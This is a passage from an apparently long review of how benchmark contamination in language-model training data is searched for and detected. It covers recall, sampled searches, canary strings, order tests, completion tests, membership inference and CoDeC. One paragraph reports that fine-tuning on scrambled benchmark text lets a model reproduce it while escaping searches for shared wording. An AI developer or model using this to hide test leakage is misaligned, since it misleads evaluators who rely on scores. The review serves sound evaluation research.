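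One of the templates comes from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The question asks for the larger of two numbers whose sum is 25 and whose difference is 11. The corpus contains the same question with a sum of 139 and a difference of 19, followed by the solution. That page doesn't reveal the benchmark answer, 18, but it shows the method, which is adding the sum and the difference and halving the result.

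The softer search flagged only about 9% more items than exact matching, a small increase compared with the figures for MBPP and CodeForces. The studies used different corpora and mostly different benchmarks, but the kind of match matters too. SoftMatcha 2 compares words individually and in order, so it cannot match "U.S." with "United States", let alone recognise a problem retold as a different story. Its index needs 21.6 terabytes of storage for 6.7 terabytes of text and took 54 hours to build, although 95% of the test searches then finished in under 0.3 seconds.

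### Translated items

Translating a benchmark item changes its words but not the problem or its answer. *K2-Horizon* acknowledges that its search for shared word sequences will not find translated items, and the training data includes an Arabic corpus.

In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) tested whether translated test items can affect English scores. They trained four small open models on English questions in the format of MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, plus Arabic translations of 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of MMLU's test items. They then tested the models on the original English items. Accuracy rose in all four models with each increase in Arabic material. The total gain from 0% to 100% ranged from 2.8 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B to 11.3 for Mistral-7B. Two detection methods based on signs of memorised English text in a model's output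 mostly failed to detect the exposure.

The experiment shows that knowledge of leaked items can pass from one language to another, but it probably exaggerates the effect of accidental leaks, because the models trained directly on the test items with no other web text mixed in. Models that saw more translations also received more training overall, so some of the gain may have come from extra practice with multiple-choice questions. The results were less consistent on XQuAD, a reading test that supplies the passage containing the answer. After training on the full set of translations, three models scored higher than before, but Mistral's score fell from 0.302 to 0.114. Abbas and colleagues point out that exposure to the question matters less when the answer is already in the passage.

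Translated items also seem to be uncommon in Olmo 3's data, which is mostly English. In the sample of 2,350 pairs from Spiesberger and colleagues, only about 30 were in a different human language from the benchmark item. One was a line of Python for sorting a dictionary by its values, with a comment in Chinese. A multilingual corpus could contain many more. If a benchmark has a published translation, an evaluator can search for its exact text, but finding other translations requires an embedding model that produces similar vectors for the same text in different languages.

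### The cost of searching by meaning

As in the FlexTab audit, similarity between embeddings is not enough to identify a duplicate. In the Olmo 3 study, duplicates made up less than 1% of pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.35 and only 60–85% of pairs above 0.8, so a person or another model has to read the candidates. Reading 500 candidates for each item in MBPP's test set and the CodeForces sample would mean checking more than 360,000 pairs. Embedding 1% of the pretraining data took about two days on eight high-end GPUs, so embedding all of it would take roughly 200 days on the same machine.

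A smaller judge would need less compute to read the candidates. Spiesberger and colleagues trained one for CodeForces on the larger judge's labels, and it found 84% of the duplicates in a test set while wrongly accepting three of 384 other pairs. But a quarter of the pairs in that test set were duplicates, compared with about one in 200 of the candidates in the search. At that rate, 10,000 candidates would include about 50 duplicates. The small judge would find about 42 and wrongly accept about 78 other pairs, so nearly two-thirds of its matches would be false. A test set in which duplicates are as rare as they are among the search candidates would have revealed this problem.

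*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes a search of this kind that NVIDIA ran on its post-training data despite these drawbacks. To check the judge, NVIDIA planted altered copies of benchmark questions, including paraphrases, translations and more abstract versions. The judge caught 87.5% of the contaminated samples in one test and 79.1% in another, and wrongly flagged only one harmless sample. In the real search, it marked about 3% of the candidate pairs as severe contamination. Planted copies are a good way to measure what a judge misses, but they cover only the kinds of change the developers thought of.

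The result also depends on what the evaluator counts as contamination. NVIDIA's judge counts a training sample as contaminated if it reveals how to solve a benchmark question, and as harmless if it only resembles the question in style. The developers remove only severely contaminated samples, so they could keep or remove the MATH template with changed numbers, depending on how severe the judge rates a leaked method.

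If different problems that share an algorithm did not count as duplicates, the 1,150 confirmed CodeForces pairs would fall to about 420, fewer than one per problem. The share of problems with a duplicate would probably be well below 76%. Readers could apply their own definition of a duplicate if they knew how many benchmark items each type affected, but the published breakdown counts only pairs.

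## What an empty search result can establish

One verified match shows that a benchmark item is in the corpus, but an empty search can't rule the item out, because it may be in a part of the corpus that nobody searched or in a form that the matching rule misses. Gorla and Puduppully say that T4, too, can show the presence of contamination but not its absence. An empty result still lowers the probability of contamination, by an amount that depends on how likely the search was to find a leak if there was one.

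### The update rule

Suppose an evaluator thinks, before searching, that an item has leaked with probability *p*. If it has leaked, the search will find it with probability *r*, the recall of the search. Suppose also that the evaluator opens every match and discards the coincidences, so that there are no false positives. A clean item then always gives an empty result, while a leaked one does so with probability 1 − *r*. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a leak after an empty search is

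*p*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *r*) + 1 − *p*)

If the probability of contamination is 50% before the search and the search has a recall of 30%, an empty result lowers that probability to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.5), or 41%. With a recall of 95%, it falls to about 5%. A recall of 30% is realistic for tables. In the FlexTab audit, row hashing found eight of the 25 evaluation tables now known to have leaked, or 32%.

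The starting probability matters as much as the recall:

| Probability of a leak before the search | After an empty search with 30% recall | With 80% recall | With 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 41% | 17% | 5% |
| 90% | 86% | 64% | 31% |

The bottom row applies to popular Kaggle tables and share prices, which Gorla and Puduppully advise evaluators to presume contaminated. Two of Tabula-8B's ten best results were on datasets for which they report no contamination, one of Udemy courses and one of German football seasons. They list course IDs among the strings they searched for, presumably for the Udemy dataset, but a copy of that table without its ID column would not have matched. They describe no search for the football data. If an evaluator starts with a 90% probability of contamination for such widely available data, an empty search with low recall barely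 lowers it, and it would be a mistake to call either dataset clean.

### Searching a random sample

When a corpus is too large to search completely, an evaluator can search a random part of it. If the sample is a share *f* of the corpus, and an item has *k* copies in independent places, the chance that the sample contains none of them is

(1 − *f*)^*k*

If a search of a 1% sample finds no copies of an item, it excludes, at 95% confidence, only 299 or more independent copies in the corpus, because the probability of missing every copy first falls below 5% at that number. The search would miss an item with 100 copies 37% of the time. These figures assume that the matching rule detects every copy in the sample. If it detects only half of them, the limit rises to 598 copies.

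Spiesberger and colleagues searched a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data, drawn in proportion from each source to avoid missing a whole source by chance. They found no semantic duplicate of any of MuSR's 250 murder mysteries in the sample or in the post-training data, which they searched in full. They later write that MuSR has no natural duplicates in the Olmo 3 corpus, which goes further than a 1% sample allows. Even if every story had one copy scattered somewhere in the pretraining data, a 1% sample would miss all 250 copies 8% of the time. The claim is much better supported for the post-training data. The mistake matters little for the experiment that follows, because the training runs they compare start from the same model and differ only in the duplicates added.

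### Copies in the same place

The formula fails when copies are clustered. Suppose 500 benchmark items have leaked with one copy each, and an evaluator searches a random 1% of the corpus. If the copies are scattered independently, the chance of finding none is 0.99^500, or 0.7%. If all 500 are in one file, the evaluator has a 99% chance of missing that file and finding none. The expected number of matches is five in both cases, but with a single file it comes from a 1% chance of finding all 500.

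Benchmarks usually spread as whole files, so clustering is the normal case. It is especially strong in T4, where all 753 rows of the labour dataset are in one of about 150 archives. An evaluator who searched 15 archives at random would have missed every row nine times in ten, even with a perfect matching rule. Gorla and Puduppully also give the number of archives for some of their other matches, which allows the same calculation:

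| Record in T4 | Archives that contain it | Chance that 15 random archives miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The 753 labour records | 1 | 90% |
| Bitcoin price for May 27, 2019 | 3 | 73% |
| Bitcoin price for April 20, 2021 | 4 | 65% |
| A row with both "2021-11-30" and "Tuesday" | 24 | 6% |

The labour dataset and the date with its weekday have similar numbers of matching records, 753 and 844, but very different chances of being missed by the search. That chance depends more on how many separate places the records appear in than on how many copies there are.

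An evaluator can avoid much of this problem by sampling rows instead of whole archives. A random 1% of the rows in every archive would contain seven or eight of the labour records on average, and would miss all of them only about once in 2,000 tries. The program would still have to download and unpack every archive, but it would have fewer rows to compare. Sampling 1% of the tables would be no better than sampling archives, since the labour records are probably all in one table.

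### The audit in The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data

A sampled search can support a narrower conclusion than "no contamination", as *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* illustrates. The researchers trained models on four web corpora and found that a model did better on a benchmark when word frequencies in its corpus were similar to those in the benchmark. Leaked test questions could produce the same pattern, since they would raise both the similarity and the score. To check for leaks, the researchers sampled up to a million documents from each corpus and searched them for 13-word sequences from 12 benchmarks. For nine of the benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of the items matched in any sample.

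A sample of a million documents is a very small part of the corpora. For another part of the study, the researchers filtered 630 million rows of web text, apparently from DCLM, one of the four corpora. A million documents is 0.16% of that, so an item with no match in the sample could still have up to about 1,900 independent copies in the full text.

A full search of similar data gives much higher figures. In the sample from DCLM, 0.64% of MMLU items and 0.08% of ARC-Challenge items matched. Xu and colleagues indexed all of DCLM-baseline and classed 28.4% of MMLU items and 34.1% of ARC-Challenge items as dirty, even though their rule is generally stricter, requiring at least 80% of an item's strings to match instead of just one run of words. The two studies may have used different versions of the corpus and different parts of the benchmarks, but most of the gap probably comes from the size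 of the sample. The audit's low percentages are therefore not estimates of how much of each benchmark has leaked.

An empty search result can still rule out some explanations. SWAG, a test in which the model chooses the most plausible next sentence, has about 113,000 questions. If a tenth of them each appeared once at a random place in the 630 million rows, a sample of a million rows should contain about 18 of them. The researchers report a match rate of 0.00%, which could be rounded down from at most five matches, so scattered leakage on that scale is very unlikely. Leakage of 1% of the questions would produce only about two matches. The sample can't exclude that, but leakage this small could raise the score by at most one percentage point.

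The researchers conclude that contamination is unlikely to explain their result on SWAG. This is reasonable if leaked questions are scattered, but if a single web page contained thousands of them, the sample would miss that page 99.8% of the time. For MMLU and the science test SciQ, they accept that the audit does not rule out an effect. They have better evidence for their method of selecting training documents, because when they retrained the model without the matching documents, 3.40 of the original 4.13 percentage points of improvement remained.

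### Complete searches with low recall

Searching the whole corpus eliminates sampling error, but the filter can still miss duplicates. The best single standard filter that Spiesberger and colleagues tested caught 6.5% of the known semantic duplicates for CodeForces. Suppose an item has a 50% chance of having one such duplicate in the corpus. If a filter with this recall checks every document and finds nothing, that chance falls only to 48%. The same filter may find nearly every exact copy, so an empty result could be strong evidence against exact copies but almost no evidence against reworded ones.

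*QVAC Genesis III* (2026), a paper on a large set of machine-written science and mathematics texts, draws the much broader conclusion that its low contamination figures ensure that all its reported scores "are trustworthy". The developers ran decon, Ai2's search program, on all 159.6 million documents. They flagged a document if it shared at least 60% of an answer or 40% of a passage with a benchmark item, and they confirmed 17 contaminated documents. None matched the test set of GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, and three of 56,168 entries from MMLU's test set matched. MMLU's test set has 14,042 questions, exactly a quarter of that number, so the developers probably counted each question once per answer option.

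The search gives good reason to think few exact copies are in the corpus. The developers read 190 matches with the reading test SQuAD and found that they were false positives. But they do not report the search's recall, and reworded questions are the greater risk in this kind of corpus. The 17 documents were in the corpus because a language model had repeated benchmark questions word for word while generating text. A model that can do this could also have reworded the questions or changed their numbers, and a search for shared wording would miss many of these versions.

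A software bug can also lower recall. *Olmo 3* reports that the first version of the team's decontamination procedure failed to remove matches with SQuAD v2 because it prepared the text incorrectly. It also mishandled DROP, another reading test, because DROP's items are short questions about a passage. The team found these bugs while refining the procedure, but an evaluator who sees only the final count cannot tell such a bug from a clean corpus.

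### Choosing which datasets to search

Gorla and Puduppully concentrated on the datasets where Tabula-8B did best. This was a sensible use of limited computing power, since leaks in those datasets would matter most for the claims about the model. They found that eight of the top ten were contaminated, which shows that at least eight of UniPredict's 165 datasets (4.8%) are affected but doesn't establish the overall contamination rate.

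The true share could be close to that or far above it. Suppose 33 of the 165 datasets are contaminated and contamination greatly raises a model's score. Eight of those 33 could reach the top ten, along with two of the 132 clean ones. Now suppose 132 datasets are contaminated and contamination has no effect on scores. The top ten would then be typical of the whole set, so about eight of them would be contaminated. Both cases fit the finding, but the overall rate is 20% in the first and 80% in the second.

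Searching for a random sample of the other 155 datasets would help separate these cases. If an evaluator searched for 30 of them and found contamination in 12, then probably between about 25% and 58% of the 155 would have contamination that a search could find. The true contamination rate could be higher, because the search would miss some leaks.

The two researchers do not always follow their own warning. They once call a group of datasets "non-contaminated" because the tables have nothing to do with share prices or finance. They had not systematically searched for lower-scoring datasets, so the accurate label is "not known to be contaminated". The same applies to the 114 datasets left in their averages after they exclude contaminated ones. If some of those have also leaked, the comparison does not separate contaminated from clean datasets as well as it appears to.

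### Training stages outside the search

An empty search result is direct evidence only about the data searched. Tabula-8B was trained first on Llama 3's undisclosed pretraining data and then on T4. Suppose that a dataset has a 50% chance of being in each, independently. The chance that it is in at least one is then 75%. A perfect search of T4 that finds nothing lowers this to 50%, which is the chance that the dataset is in Llama 3's data. If the search has a recall of 30%, the chance falls only to 71%. In practice, popular tables are more likely to be in both, so an empty search of T4 is also slight evidence that the dataset is not in Llama 3's data.

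NVIDIA's search for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* has a similar limit because it covered only the post-training data. It found nothing there to remove for eight of the 30 benchmarks. But both models began as earlier NVIDIA models, and before post-training they were trained on another trillion tokens to imitate a larger model's predictions. Questions from those eight benchmarks could have been in any of that earlier data. The larger model could also have passed on what it had learned from leaked questions.

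In *Enhancing Tabular Learners with Context-Aware Semantic Embeddings*, Schindler, Schambach and Höhne (2026) took Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google whose pretraining corpus is closed, and trained it further on T4, an open corpus. Their method, CASE, uses the model's internal representation of each table row as extra input for conventional table predictors. It improved results on CARTE and TextTab, two benchmarks of text-heavy tables. Training drew about 1.1 million tables from T4, so a benchmark table in the corpus had roughly a one in four chance of being used.

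Spinaci and colleagues searched T4 for CARTE's tables, using string similarity to compare combinations of column names and cell values, and found no evidence of them. Schindler and colleagues infer from this that direct leakage from T4 did not cause the improvement. The search they describe covers only CARTE, though they also tested the method on the TextTab and TabArena benchmarks, and they do not give the search's recall. A comparison that relies on column names could miss a table with renamed columns and recoded labels, which is how the labour dataset appears in T4.

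Google has not published Gemma 3's pretraining data, so for that stage Schindler and colleagues argue from the model's behaviour. Its accuracy rises as it sees more solved rows, whereas they would expect a model that had memorised the answers to do well from the start. But memorisation could also produce this rise, for example if the extra rows help the model recognise a table it has seen before. They also found that on CARTE's classification tasks, the language model alone needed only eight solved rows to beat TabICLv2, a leading table predictor that had access to all the training rows. Good results from so few examples could come from memorised tables or from general knowledge, which TabICLv2 lacks because it does little with text by default.

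Two further checks have the same weakness. When Schindler and colleagues replaced the letters in all column names and text with a cipher, the method's advantage disappeared. This shows that the model uses the meaning of the text, but the cipher would also make a memorised table unrecognisable. They also found a large improvement on STRABLE, a benchmark released in 2026. However, a new benchmark can consist of old tables, so the evaluator needs to know when each table was first published. T4's tables date from 2023 or earlier, so tables first published later cannot have come from that corpus. The improvement may well be genuine, but the case against contamination is weaker for TextTab and TabArena than for CARTE, and for Gemma 3's data it rests on indirect evidence.

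### Measuring recall with planted copies

All these calculations depend on recall, which an evaluator cannot measure from an ordinary search. The evaluator can estimate it by planting copies of benchmark items in the data to be searched, running the whole search as usual, and counting how many of the copies it finds. The planted copies should go into a separate version of the corpus, so that no model trains on them. They should also be altered in the ways real copies are, which for tables means renamed and missing columns, rounded numbers and recoded labels.

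NVIDIA tested its judge on more than 10,000 altered versions of benchmark questions, covering 13 kinds of alteration, and a similar number of harmless texts on the same subjects. The judge's recall was 87.5% for questions from Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, and 79.1% for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

These figures make it possible to estimate how many contaminated samples the real search missed. If the 20,671 training samples that NVIDIA removed were between 79.1% and 87.5% of the contaminated ones, about 3,000 to 5,500 remain. The figures also help interpret the results for the eight benchmarks without matches. With a recall of 80%, an empty result lowers the probability of a leaked sample from 50% to 17%.

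Both estimates may be too optimistic. NVIDIA reports recall for the judge alone, but in the real search an earlier step selects the candidates the judge receives. If that step misses 10% of the contaminated samples, the overall recall falls to 79% for Terminal-Bench and 71% for GPQA. Recall also differed by eight points between the two benchmarks, so it could be quite different for the other 28.

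The choice of planted copies can make a search look better than it is. *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on keeping reliable records of what AI agents do, describes this problem in a test of a program that removes passwords and other credentials from those records. The program found all 14 planted credentials, but the developers had shaped them to fit the program's own rules. They point out that the result doesn't show whether the rules cover the credentials agents encounter in practice. An evaluator who writes both the matching rule and the planted copies can easily create the same problem.

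Fourteen is also a small sample. Even for credentials of the same kind, finding 14 out of 14 shows only that recall is at least 81%, at 95% confidence. A search would have to find 59 out of 59 to show that recall is at least 95%. An evaluator who wants separate figures for renamed columns, rounded numbers and recoded labels needs 59 planted copies of each kind.

Copies made by other people are a useful additional test of a search method, because the evaluator did not design them. If a search method for T4 starts from the benchmark's version of the labour dataset and cannot find the three versions in R packages, it would probably miss similar copies of other tables.

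Two different searches of the same corpus also give a rough check without any planting. If one finds *m* leaked tables, the other finds *n*, and *s* appear in both results, the estimated total is *mn*/*s*. In the FlexTab audit, row hashing found eight tables and the embedding search found 25, including those eight. The estimated total is therefore 8 × 25/8, or 25, which would mean that the embedding search found everything. This estimate is likely too low, because the formula assumes that the two searches miss tables independently. Both methods are best at finding nearly exact copies, so a table with rounded numbers and recoded labels could escape both.

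### What to report

Readers can apply the update rule only if the evaluator reports how much of the corpus the search covered and how well it worked. The table sets out this information for the searches in this section:

| Source | Data searched | Matching rule | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *QVAC Genesis III* | all 159.6 million documents | 60% of an answer or 40% of a passage | none given |
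| *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* | up to a million documents from each of four corpora | one shared run of 13 words | none given |
| Gorla and Puduppully | share of T4 not given | names, column headings and combinations of values | none given |
| Spiesberger and colleagues | 1% of pretraining data, all post-training data | similar embeddings, then two language models | first judge found at least 96% of pairs with the same task, 70–84% of pairs with a more general training problem |
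| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | all post-training data | shared wording or similar embeddings, then a language model | judge found 79–88% of planted copies |

Only the last two sources measure recall, and both measure it for the judge, not the whole search. The gap is most serious for T4. Gorla and Puduppully recommend that developers report the share of the corpus they searched, but their own paper does not give it for any of the datasets, so it is unclear whether they searched every archive for each pattern or stopped once they found a match. This uncertainty matters a great deal for the datasets without a match, though it does not affect the matches they found.

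A good report would list every dataset the evaluator searched for, including those with no matches, and explain how the evaluator chose them. It would give the exact search patterns and the threshold for a match, so that others could repeat the search. If the search covered only a sample, the report should say whether the evaluator drew it from archives, tables or rows, because clustering affects each kind of sample differently. It should also name the training stages that nobody searched.

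For the Udemy dataset, an evaluator might report searching all 148 T4 archives for course IDs and titles and finding no match. The evaluator might also report that the same search found 45 of 50 planted tables with renamed or missing columns, a recall of 90%, and that Llama 3's pretraining data could not be searched. A reader who had put the probability of a copy in T4 at 90% could then lower it to about 47%, which is still too high to call the dataset clean.

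## Testing the model when the corpus cannot settle the question

A test on Tabula-8B itself covers what the model learned during Llama 3's pretraining, which a search of T4 misses. Every training stage shaped the model's weights, so a leaked item from any stage can leave a trace. But the trace may be too weak to detect, and a test that detects one rarely shows which document caused it. A corpus search identifies the document but can't show that the model learned anything from it.

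Some tests need only a chat window. Others need the probability the model gives to each word of a chosen text, which many commercial services don't provide, and the most demanding need the model's weights.

### Canary strings

Developers use canary strings to filter training data, but evaluators can also test a finished model by asking it to write one out. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks from 2022, made the practice popular. According to the online post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, many later benchmarks used longer strings that contained BIG-bench's, so that filtering out the original would remove their files too.

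BIG-bench's canary string includes an identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits, which allows about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities, so a model can't guess it. A model that reproduces the identifier without web search must have had the string in its training data.

According to the post, the models that could reproduce the string include GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, from late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. An earlier post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, infers that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. Reproducing the string is not enough to support this, because the string also appears in blog posts about evaluation, which may contain no test items.

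The evidence for GPT-4 is stronger because it concerns the benchmark's own files, not just text that mentions them. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) quotes a test on 19 BIG-bench tasks in which the base version of the model recalled large parts of the code for four of them.

A model that can't produce the string may still have trained on copies of the benchmark that lack it, or have seen the string too rarely to memorise it. Many benchmarks also have no such string. Braun points out that MMLU, MATH, HellaSwag and ARC, four of the most widely used, were released without one.

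Google's data filters do not look for canary strings. Dave Orr confirmed this in an online discussion and explained that Google searches for the text of the benchmarks instead. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* argues that this is weaker because it lets in any benchmark that Google did not think to include in its search. The post expects it also to let in transcripts of models working through test problems, and conversations such as one between ornithologists about a question on hummingbirds. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini (apparently Orr) replied that a search for the question's text should catch both, whether or not the page has a canary string. The commenter considered Google's filter stronger than a canary filter but would personally have used both, and *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* also favors using both.

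The commenter is right about pages that quote a question, since people rarely include canary strings when they discuss one. But that does not help with benchmarks missing from Google's list. Searching for one fixed string as well would take little extra work, and the main loss would be some harmless posts about evaluation.

Because Google does not remove documents that contain the canary string, Gemini's ability to reproduce it is almost no evidence of whether the other filter worked. The same result is more informative for Claude Opus 4.5. According to the post, Anthropic's public statements often strongly imply that it filters by canary string, so some documents probably got past that filter.

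### The order of the questions

The questions in a benchmark usually have no natural order, but the published file has to put them in one. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, test whether a model prefers that order to others. They join the questions in the published order and add up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the text. They then shuffle the questions and repeat the calculation many times. If *k* of *m* shuffled versions score higher than the published one, the p-value is

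*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*m* + 1)

With 99 shuffles, none of them scoring higher, *p* is 0.01.

To see why this is valid, suppose the model has never seen the file and the benchmark's creators put the questions in random order. The published order is then one more shuffle. It is as likely to rank first out of 100 as to rank 57th, so it will rank first only 1% of the time. This holds however the model works and whichever questions are easy for it.

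The number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can be, and a very small p-value requires billions of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also divide the file into 50 blocks. For each block, they subtract the average score of the shuffled versions from the score of the published order. They then use a t-test to check whether the average difference across blocks is above zero.

To measure the test's sensitivity, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text plus ten test sets, most of about 1,000 questions. The version with blocks gave these results:

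| Copies in the training data | Test sets | p-values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | BoolQ, HellaSwag, OpenbookQA | 0.16, 0.48, 0.46 |
| 10 | MNLI, TruthfulQA, Natural Questions | 2 × 10⁻¹¹, 3 × 10⁻¹³, practically zero |
| 50 | PIQA and two parts of MMLU | practically zero |
| 100 | another part of MMLU | practically zero |

A further experiment with one to seven copies put the limit of reliable detection at about four.

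The test measures the model's memory of which question follows which, so it can't detect items that leaked one at a time. If a crawler collected 1,000 questions from 1,000 separate quiz pages, the model could memorise every one without ever seeing question 2 after question 1, and no order would be more familiar to it than another. For the same reason, the test misses reworded questions and copies shuffled before publication.

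The test can give false alarms when the published order is not random. Oren and colleagues left out 14 of MMLU's files because the test flagged them even for GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, or BioMedLM, which was trained only on biomedical literature. Tables are often sorted. The labour dataset lists its 428 working women first and then the other 325, and price tables are in date order. Shuffling destroys these patterns, so a model could prefer the original order without having seen the file.

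Oren and colleagues also tested four open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on ARC-Easy, a school science test. They ran 28 tests on these models, not counting MMLU, so the chance of at least one value that low was nearly 3% even without any leaks. They conclude that the models probably had not seen most of the test sets more than 2 to 10 times, but this conclusion applies only to whole files in the published order.

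### Completing a record from memory

In a completion test, the evaluator gives the model the start of a benchmark item and checks whether it can supply the rest. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) describes a version by Golchin and Surdeanu in which the prompt also names the dataset and the split (such as the test set) that the item comes from.

In *Elephants Never Forget* (2024), Bordt and colleagues adapted the method to tables. Their header test gives the model the first lines of a file, cut off in the middle of a row. One example uses Adult, a dataset of US census records, and stops partway through the third person's occupation. The model completed the row and continued with a person aged 53 with a survey weight of 234721, which matches the real fourth row. That weight cannot be worked out from the rows above it, so the model must have memorised it. But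 the first few rows of a popular dataset appear in many tutorials, so this is not evidence that the model has memorised later rows.

In their other three tests, the model must produce the next row, the first token of the next row, or one missing field. Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) ran all four tests on six open models in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*. On the Adult dataset, every model failed all 250 attempts at each of these three tests, even though copies of it are all over the web.

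At least some of the first-token scores of zero look like errors. On Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the largest Qwen model completed 182 of 250 rows correctly but scored zero out of 250 on the first-token test. According to the paper, both tests use the same completions, so every correct row should also have passed the first-token test.

Silvestri and colleagues propose easier, multiple-choice questions. The evaluator hides a fifth of a row's columns and gives five options for the missing values, or shows five rows and asks which one is real. They compare the model with random guessing by counting the questions that only the model got right and those that only the guesser got right. If the model knew nothing useful, the two counts should be about equal. By this standard, they found contamination in four of eight well-known tables.

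Beating random guessing isn't enough to show that a model has seen a table. The wrong options can combine values that rarely go together, such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate, and a model can reject these without having seen the table. Silvestri and colleagues accept that this is the weakest level of evidence. They also compare the models with baselines that guess using how common each value is, but these baselines ignore which values go together. They also replace names and categories with codes, which prevents general knowledge from helping but makes a memorised table harder to recognise. A new table on the same subject, which no model could have seen, would be a better control.

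### Completions of deleted text

A model can also complete a text that was not in its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu and six colleagues pretrained a model, collected texts that it could complete word for word, deleted those texts from the data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete about 40% of them, according to Liu's slides on the study, *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?* (2025). When the team deleted everything that shared even a run of five tokens with the texts, the share fell to about 1%.

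The team attributes these completions to near-copies that the deletion missed and to the model's ability to continue a pattern. The texts the model could still complete after the strictest deletion include a run of dates in December, a list that counts up from "Part 1", and the US presidents with their terms of office. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with the open model OLMo-2-1B and found that many of the texts the model completed were software licences and other boilerplate.

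Liu and colleagues still regard a verbatim completion as strong evidence that the model saw the text or something very close to it. The evidence is strongest when the evaluator asks for something unpredictable, such as a survey weight or the last digits of a Bitcoin price.

Liu also describes an experiment in which the team fine-tuned a model on scrambled versions of a new text, with random capitals and some tokens replaced. The scrambled versions shared no runs of tokens with the original, but after a few training steps the model could write out the original. A developer could therefore train on a benchmark in a form that a search for shared wording would miss.

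### Membership inference

Membership inference methods estimate whether a model was trained on a text by checking whether the model predicts it better than expected. The simplest method uses the average log-probability of the tokens, which tends to be higher for text the model has seen. But some texts are easy to predict even if the model has not seen them, so one variant uses only the least likely tokens, and another adjusts for how well the text compresses.

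These methods barely work on single items. Researchers usually report the methods' accuracy as an AUC, which is the chance that a random training item scores higher than a random unseen one, so guessing gives 50%. Braun cites results for two test sets that Oren and colleagues had put into training data once or twice. Six methods had AUCs between 46% and 53% on these sets.

Many of the stronger published results come from flawed comparisons, in which the training items are older than the unseen ones. On WikiMIA, a common test of these methods, Braun found that a classifier could separate the two groups with 86% accuracy without using the model under test.

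Dataset inference combines the weak signals from many items. The evaluator compares the suspect benchmark with a validation set of similar items the model has not seen, and tests whether the benchmark looks more familiar to the model on average. A suitable validation set is hard to find. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, compared the training and test parts of the same benchmark. For three sizes of OLMo 2, an earlier model family from Ai2, the method correctly flagged the training part of GSM8K. But it also flagged the training parts of MMLU and DROP, which the developers had not trained on. These false positives may have occurred because the two parts of a benchmark differ in difficulty or style.

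Post-hoc dataset inference uses a language model to write the validation set. When trained on only 2,000 texts, about as many as a typical benchmark contains, that model wrote imitations that a classifier could easily tell from the real texts. When Zarzecki and colleagues used imitations from a model trained on far more text, correct answers rose from 12 to 23 out of 32.

### CoDeC

CoDeC, which Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, introduced, needs no validation set. It records the average log-probability that the model gives to the tokens of a benchmark item, then puts another item from the same benchmark in front and measures again. If the benchmark is new to the model, the extra item usually helps, because it shows the format and vocabulary. If the model has memorised the benchmark, the extra item has little to teach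 and can disrupt recall. The contamination score is

score = (number of items with Δ < 0) / *N*

where Δ is the log-probability with the extra item minus the log-probability without it, and *N* is the number of items. If the extra item lowers the log-probability for 850 of 1,000 questions, the score is 85%.

Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models with known training data. It separated datasets the models had trained on from newer ones with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 89.6% for the compression method. They treat scores above 80% as a warning sign. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60%, so they recommend comparing several models on the same dataset.

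A high CoDeC score doesn't prove that the benchmark was in the training data, as Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge. After they fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, the CoDeC score was also high for MMLU questions the model had not seen. CoDeC therefore responds to familiarity with a type of question. This is a problem for benchmarks such as GSM8K, which come with a training set that developers are free to use, because a model trained only on that set could get a high CoDeC score on the test set.

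Zarzecki and colleagues put CoDeC and both kinds of dataset inference through 335 tests on models with documented training data. The methods gave the right answer in 201 of them, or 60%. The table breaks this down and adds a comparison that the paper does not make, with someone who always answers "not trained on":

| Method | Tests | Right answers | Right answers from always saying "not trained on" |
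|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference | 144 | 105 | 96 |
| Post-hoc dataset inference | 47 | 25 | 28 |
| CoDeC | 144 | 71 | 96 |
| Total | 335 | 201 | 220 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to CoDeC. Many of the tests require identifying which part of a dataset the model trained on, a finer distinction than CoDeC is designed to make. Zarzecki and colleagues also count inconclusive scores, between 60% and 80%, as wrong. Their answer key relies on developers' documentation, so detecting an undocumented leak counts as an error. But evaluators usually need to know whether the test questions themselves leaked, and none of the three methods can reliably determine that.

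CoDeC may also be unsuitable for Tabula-8B. Gardner and colleagues trained the model on several rows of a table at a time so that it would learn from the earlier rows. An extra row might therefore help it even with a table it has memorised.

### Probing internal activations

Memorisation might also be visible in a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing a text. An evaluator can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate benchmark items from unseen ones by their activations. But the probe will use any difference between the two groups, including subject and style.

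Braun designed a procedure to remove this error. The probe is applied to the activations at the end of the question, before the answer. A probe applied after the answer could detect whether the model can answer correctly, but the test is meant to find out why it can. Braun trains a separate probe for each layer and measures how accuracy changes in later layers, because differences in wording are already detectable at the first layer.

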